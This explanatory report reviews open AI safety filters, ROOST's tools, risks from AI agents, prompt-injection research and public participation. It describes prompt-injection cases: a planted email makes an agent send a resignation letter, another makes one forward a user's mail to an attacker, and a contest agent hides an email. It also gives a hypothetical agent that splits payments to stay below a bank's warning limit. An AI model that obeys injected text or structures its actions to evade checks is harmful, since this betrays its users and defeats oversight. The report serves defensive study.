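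Mistral reports an F1 of 91.3 per cent on a test of how well Shieldstral adapts to new categories. However, its own researchers designed the test and generated the examples in much the same way as some of the training data, though with separate categories and different language models. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* why such claims are hard to check. A filter may do well on a benchmark because its default classifications happen to match the policy, then fail when a developer's rules differ from those defaults. In ROOST's own tests, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with brief ones. Ponak also reports that the vast majority of open safety models released in 2026 or added to ROOST's collection accept custom policies. Developers therefore nominally have the control they asked for, but it is less clear how reliably the filters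 apply those policies.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard offers a cruder form of control. It sorts content into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the developer chooses whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a competing system, objects that developers can't set a different policy for each category or adjust the sensitivity smoothly. The choice of mode also affects Qwen3Guard's benchmark scores. The largest version's reported average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each of seven benchmarks. With either mode throughout, it would average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier open filter. Developers can reasonably pick the mode that suits their product, but they have to pick it before seeing the results.

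Qwen3Guard made a much bigger advance on languages, supporting 119 languages and dialects, whereas the Llama Guard filters in the convening's table supported eight. Chinese and English still make up about 49 per cent of its training data. The Qwen team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 more languages, so for many of the 119 the filter must depend largely on the underlying model's earlier training. PolyGuard covers fewer languages but has more targeted data. According to *Opir* (2026), its developers built a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard therefore partly meet the wish for filters that work outside English, but the German example is a good reason to test either one in each language before relying on it.

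Progress beyond text has mostly been in filtering images. Shieldstral classifies text and images, separately or together, which helps with memes whose words are harmless without the picture. Ponak calls the newest filters "multimodal by default" but says in the same post that open filters of this kind are scarce, so there may be few new ones. Mistral's researchers found image data much harder to get than text, and only 4.5 million of their 54.1 million training examples involve images. Roblox has published a filter for voice, but video is still poorly covered.

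Explanations have improved more slowly. Of the 18 filters tested in *TRACE*, a benchmark from August 2026, only three explain their judgements, including gpt-oss-safeguard. In the convening's table, two out of 20 did, both of them programmable guardrails. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but developers can now get a trained filter that gives reasons. Such a filter is slower because it has to write out its reasoning. NVIDIA offers a model with both a quick mode and a reasoning mode, and some organisations run two filters, reserving the slower one for cases that need a justification. A written explanation can help developers spot a badly worded policy, though it may not show what actually caused the decision.

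Participants in San Francisco imagined a practical guide, a "cookbook" with advice for different skills, products, languages and legal systems. Developers now have parts of one. In the second half of 2026, ROOST published a guide to choosing open safety models, and the organization collects well-written policies that others can copy. These are a good start for someone choosing a filter, but legal advice for each country would take much more work.

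### ROOST

Much of this advice comes from ROOST, the nonprofit that grew out of research at Columbia and launched at the Paris summit. Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* reports that ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropies, so ROOST promotes tools from some of the companies that helped set it up.

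Mozilla's claim that the convening shaped some of ROOST's priorities is plausible, but the meeting's influence is hard to separate from that of the people involved. Camille François, who led the convening, now runs ROOST, and another participant, Juliet Shen, became its head of product. They would probably have cared about child safety tools even without the convening.

In July 2025 ROOST announced its first two products, Osprey and Coop. Discord donated Osprey, which lets a platform write rules for detecting abuse and investigate suspicious patterns. ROOST acquired Coop from the company Cove. Coop sends flagged content to human reviewers, records their decisions and files reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, from January 2026, says Osprey was processing over 50 million events a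 day on platforms such as Bluesky.

Coop reached version 1.0 in June 2026. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* cites an unnamed user with tens of millions of customers, who estimates that Coop cut annual spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but free software that a company can run itself should be considerably cheaper than a commercial contract. Coop and Osprey still ran separately at that point, so the convening participants' complaint about poorly connected tools still applied.

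Both products mainly serve platforms that host user posts, whereas the convening focused on developers who build on open models. The two groups overlap, since a service that generates images also needs to review and report illegal ones. ROOST's model community, which began with the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, is closer to the convening's original purpose. In July 2026 it gained a filter from Mila, a Quebec research institute, that checks whether a chatbot's reply encourages suicide or handles a young person's distress badly. Mila (2026) describes the filter as an early version that examines one reply at a time. It may therefore miss a conversation that gradually becomes dangerous.

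Open tools for child safety have developed more slowly. In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable at the end of 2025. The main advance came in November 2026, when OpenAI released a classifier and connected it to Coop. The classifier estimates whether an image shows abuse even if nobody has seen the image before, which addresses the central weakness of hash matching, that it only detects known images. It is free, but organisations must apply for access and be able to review and report flagged images.

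OpenAI also published an account of the classifier's performance, which ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the first for any classifier of this kind. The classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. OpenAI warns that precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a test set, as in the example above. No shared, independent benchmark yet exists for checking these results. A few days earlier, ROOST had begun a study of how accurate such tools are, led by Rebecca Portnoff and meant to produce a practical guide for evaluating them.

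## AI agents and public participation

The San Francisco participants discussed AI agents and public participation in separate tracks, each covering a problem that content filters don't solve. With agents, developers can't rely on a filter to catch harm that builds up over several actions, each acceptable on its own, because the text of a single message doesn't show what the system has already done. The public participation track dealt with whose idea of harm a developer's policy should follow. A filter doesn't help with that decision, since the text also doesn't show who has to live with the result.

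### Agents by degree

François and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition of an AI agent. They treat systems that act for a user as more or less agentic, depending on three groups of factors:

- **Environment and goals:** a system is more agentic if it handles many kinds of task over a long time in surroundings that may change.
- **User interface and supervision:** it is more agentic if people instruct it in ordinary language and then leave it to act.
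- **System design:** it is more agentic if it uses tools such as web search, or plans by splitting a goal into smaller ones.

By this standard, a chatbot that looks up the weather is slightly agentic, and one that plans and books a family holiday is much more agentic.

The 2025 report divides an agent's work into five steps but mostly lists risks by product. The examples below come from those lists and the report's wider discussion, and are grouped here by the step they fit best.

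| Step | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user makes a request | The request leaves out something important |
| The model interprets it and asks about preferences | The agent settles on the wrong personal details |
| The agent plans | An early mistake carries over into every later step |
| The agent uses tools | It books twice, or types private information into a public field |
| The agent reaches its goal | The user can't undo the result, or has to pay a penalty |

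Participants worked through cases in which an agent chose a babysitter or booked a vacation. According to Mozilla, they distinguished reliability from safety. A chatbot's error may be just an inconvenience, but an agent's error can cause direct, irreversible harm.

### Harm from harmless steps

Compositional risk is the risk that individually harmless actions cause harm in combination. In the report's example, a user asks for a hotel and a cab. Both bookings are valid, but together they could take the traveller to an unsafe neighbourhood late at night.

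In the more elaborate banking example, an agent has permission to check balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent find a good moment, prepare several payments just below the bank's warning limit, and schedule them for 3 a.m. The agent can then make three transfers of $9,999 instead of one transfer of $30,000, which the bank would have flagged. Banks look for customers who split payments to stay under a limit, so a real agent might be caught, but only if the bank looked at the payments together.

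François and colleagues therefore want developers to check an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as each action. A second agent could do this by monitoring the first.

Later research supports them. *SciTrace* (2026) tested agents that do scientific work and collected cases in which a monitor had approved every action but a language model judged the full run unsafe. In one case, an agent searched a database of pathogen genomes, looked up antibiotic resistance and then asked for a protein structure. A check on the sequence of actions blocked the third request. This check caught 78.8 per cent of the cases overall, but only 64.3 per cent in information science, where the danger was often stolen data. The lower figure is more relevant to web agents because they handle a lot of private data.

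Existing filters don't work well on AI agents. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, tested open filters on six sets of agent runs, and the best had an average F1 of 62.3. Their own method, which reads a language model's internal activity instead of its written verdict, reached 86.2. They also found that harmful content and unsafe tool use leave almost unrelated traces inside a model, so a detector for one is a poor detector for the other. The method requires access to a model's internals, which open weights provide.

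Other researchers try to predict trouble before it happens. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks which data an agent has seen, which tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible, and then calculates the chance of an eventual violation. In an invented example, an agent that has read private files has a 10 per cent chance of leaking them at each step, a 10 per cent chance of finishing safely, and an 80 per cent chance of carrying on as before. If *p* is the chance that it eventually leaks them, then

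*p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.5. A developer who checks only the next step sees a risk of 10 per cent, when the risk over the whole run is 50 per cent.

A monitor also has to stop an agent early enough to prevent harm, but not so early that it ruins useful work. *PASTABench* (2026) tests this timing on 1,139 runs that a language model helped generate, so real agents may fail in ways it doesn't cover. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) points out that experts still choose the risk categories for most such tests in advance. This is a serious limitation because the number of possible combinations makes compositional risk hard to anticipate.

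### Security and autonomy

The best-documented threat to web agents is prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. François and colleagues compare four designs from early 2025, each adding a safeguard to the one before:

| Design | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No security measures | The agent can take any action, including an attacker's | Proxy, from Convergence AI |
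| Injection classifier | A separate model flags suspected injections | Anthropic's computer-use model |
| Classifier for consequential actions | The user is alerted to emails and payments | OpenAI's Operator |
| Required supervision | The user must keep sensitive sites, such as a bank's, open and watch | OpenAI's Operator |

Sayash Kapoor found that a single email could make the agent Proxy summarise all of a user's emails and send them to an attacker. More safeguards would have made this less likely, but each one makes the agent less useful. Prompt-injection classifiers raise false alarms, and an agent that needs watching saves its user little time.

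The report ends its discussion of agents with five research questions:

- Which actions do agents take, what risks does each carry, and what reduces them?
- How should lists of harms cover the real-life consequences of apparently innocent actions?
- How can users and agents communicate so that badly specified requests do less damage?
- Who should be accountable and legally liable when an agent causes harm?
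- How can guardrails keep a whole system to its goal and deal with compositional risk?

Researchers have since made most progress on guardrails. The liability question needs legislators and courts as much as engineers.

### Prompt injection in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI described an attack on its browser agent that its own automated attacker had found. The attacker planted an email telling the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI concluded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

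The best public measurement of indirect prompt injection comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

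Even the lowest rate is concerning, because sending another email takes almost no effort. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5 per cent chance each time would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. However, contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeat competitions through August 2026.

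Newer models are harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for the previous model. But part of the protection comes from software around the model. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the safeguards then in use cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent.

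Many defences are also weaker than their published results suggest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of twelve published defences, most of which had reportedly stopped nearly all attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Training agents on known attacks doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

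Limits outside the model are more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is harder to write for payments, because a developer knows in advance what a secret looks like, but a fraudulent payment can look just like a real one.

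OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker. Some customers will lie to get refunds, so a sensible company caps the refunds a worker can give. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, OpenAI's software either blocks the transfer or shows it to the user for approval. This is close to the third design in the table and, like that design, only works if users read what they approve.

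Developers have little basis for comparing how well models resist prompt injection. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. Meta, the only company in the comparison with open weights, had a single test of 97 tasks.

Indirect prompt injection attacks have moved beyond laboratories. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for them. An established company has used the technique too. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as an anti-abuse measure, and has said it will stop.

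An agent that resists prompt injection can still be unsafe in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resists injection at least as well as Opus 5. But without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model tested. Agents can also do damage without an outside attacker, as in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. After disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to "low", up from "very low".

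### Reasons to ask the people affected

Better monitoring still requires someone to decide what counts as a bad outcome. François and colleagues argue that no model can be universally "aligned", because people in different places and situations want different things from it. They give four reasons for collecting public input:

- Affected people know about failures that developers miss.
- Outsiders can offset the conflicts of interest of companies that want to launch a product.
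- People should have a say in systems that affect their lives.
- Wider participation supports public laboratories and independent researchers, so that knowledge doesn't collect in a few large companies.

The first two reasons hold only if public input sometimes uncovers new problems, while the third is a democratic principle that holds regardless. Who should participate also depends on the reason. A developer looking for hidden failures should ask the people with the most relevant experience, who are unlikely to be a representative sample of the public.

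### Four ways to take part

The report lists ten points at which people could contribute, from incident reports to government policy. Four of them show how much the community's control can vary.

People label the examples in a dataset, and a model learns from their labels. The report recommends Stanford's Jury Learning, which predicts how different people would label the same text and uses a "jury" of them. This keeps their disagreements visible instead of averaging them out, though the developer still chooses the jury.

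In red teaming, participants attack a system to find its faults. People who know a dialect or a local conflict may find problems that professional testers overlook. Participants choose what to look for, but the developer decides what to fix. François and colleagues warn that developers may prefer simple tests whose findings are easy to fix. Open recruitment doesn't guarantee a broad range of views, since a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results of the Gray Swan competition.

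**System prompts.** A community writes a text about its circumstances and values, and the developer adds it to the model's standing instructions. This gives the community the most direct control, because its members can read and rewrite every word. If they run an open model themselves, no company can override the text with its own instructions, though the model may still follow it poorly.

**Localized reward models.** A reward model scores answers, and training pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. A local version learns its scores from one community's preferences. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, a common formula for the chance that someone prefers A is

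1 ÷ (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

A reward model can change an AI model's behaviour more deeply than a prompt can. But the community can't see its values in a set of scores, and it needs engineers to build and use the reward model. François and colleagues acknowledge that this extra layer may limit direct control.

### When two groups want opposite rules

Suppose a chatbot for families could alert parents when a 15-year-old mentions self-harm. Parents want an alert every time, but teenagers want none, because they would stop confiding in the chatbot and some have parents who would react violently. Separate settings for parents and teenagers can't satisfy both, since the same message either triggers an alert or doesn't.

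Red teaming would help here by letting teenagers show how an alert can put someone in danger and parents show how not sending one can. The two groups might then accept a compromise, such as sending an alert only when there is immediate danger, and warning the teenager first. But if they still disagreed, none of the four methods would resolve the dispute. A jury's verdict would depend on who chose its members, and two contradictory system prompts would leave the decision to the developer or the model.

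Using a reward model could even hide the conflict. If 60 per cent of the comparisons favoured the parents' rule, the formula would give it a score about 0.4 higher. If training strongly rewards higher scores, this small difference could make the chatbot send an alert almost every time. The majority's preference would then override that of the teenagers who took part, even though nobody had decided that it should.

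François and colleagues recognise that groups can have opposed interests, as in their example of large cars, but they recommend only "meaningful integration" of outside views and give no rule for settling such conflicts. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* lists methods for combining preferences as one topic for future research.

They partly answer two other objections. One, which they raise themselves, is that participation can become unpaid work for rich companies. They suggest informed consent with clear ways to opt in and out. However, they also cite research on blood donation in which payment reduced participation, and a company could easily use that as an excuse not to pay. The Gray Swan competition paid $40,000 in prizes. Divided equally, that would have been about $86 per person, or 15 cents per attempt.

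The other objection is that companies may consult people and then ignore them. In response, the report proposes giving tools directly to communities. This works for a group that runs its own model, but it does much less for someone whose landlord or welfare office uses an agent, because that person has no copy of the model to adjust. The proposals don't require developers to act on what people say or to explain a refusal.

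### A public forum on agents

The Collective Intelligence Project, whose director Divya Siddarth belonged to the convening's working group, helped with a public exercise on AI agents in November 2025. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how 503 people from the United States and India read briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. The Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology were among the organisations that checked the material for balance. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were industry partners.

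The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to risky uses if the agent protected privacy or needed approval before completing an action. In effect, they gave up some convenience for more security. These findings are more informative than an ordinary poll because the participants had time to learn about the subject first. However, the lab's announcement does not mention any commitment by the companies to change their products.

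The participants also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than assume them. This would work well for a traveller with dietary rules, but less well in the self-harm case, where a parent and a teenager would give the chatbot different answers.
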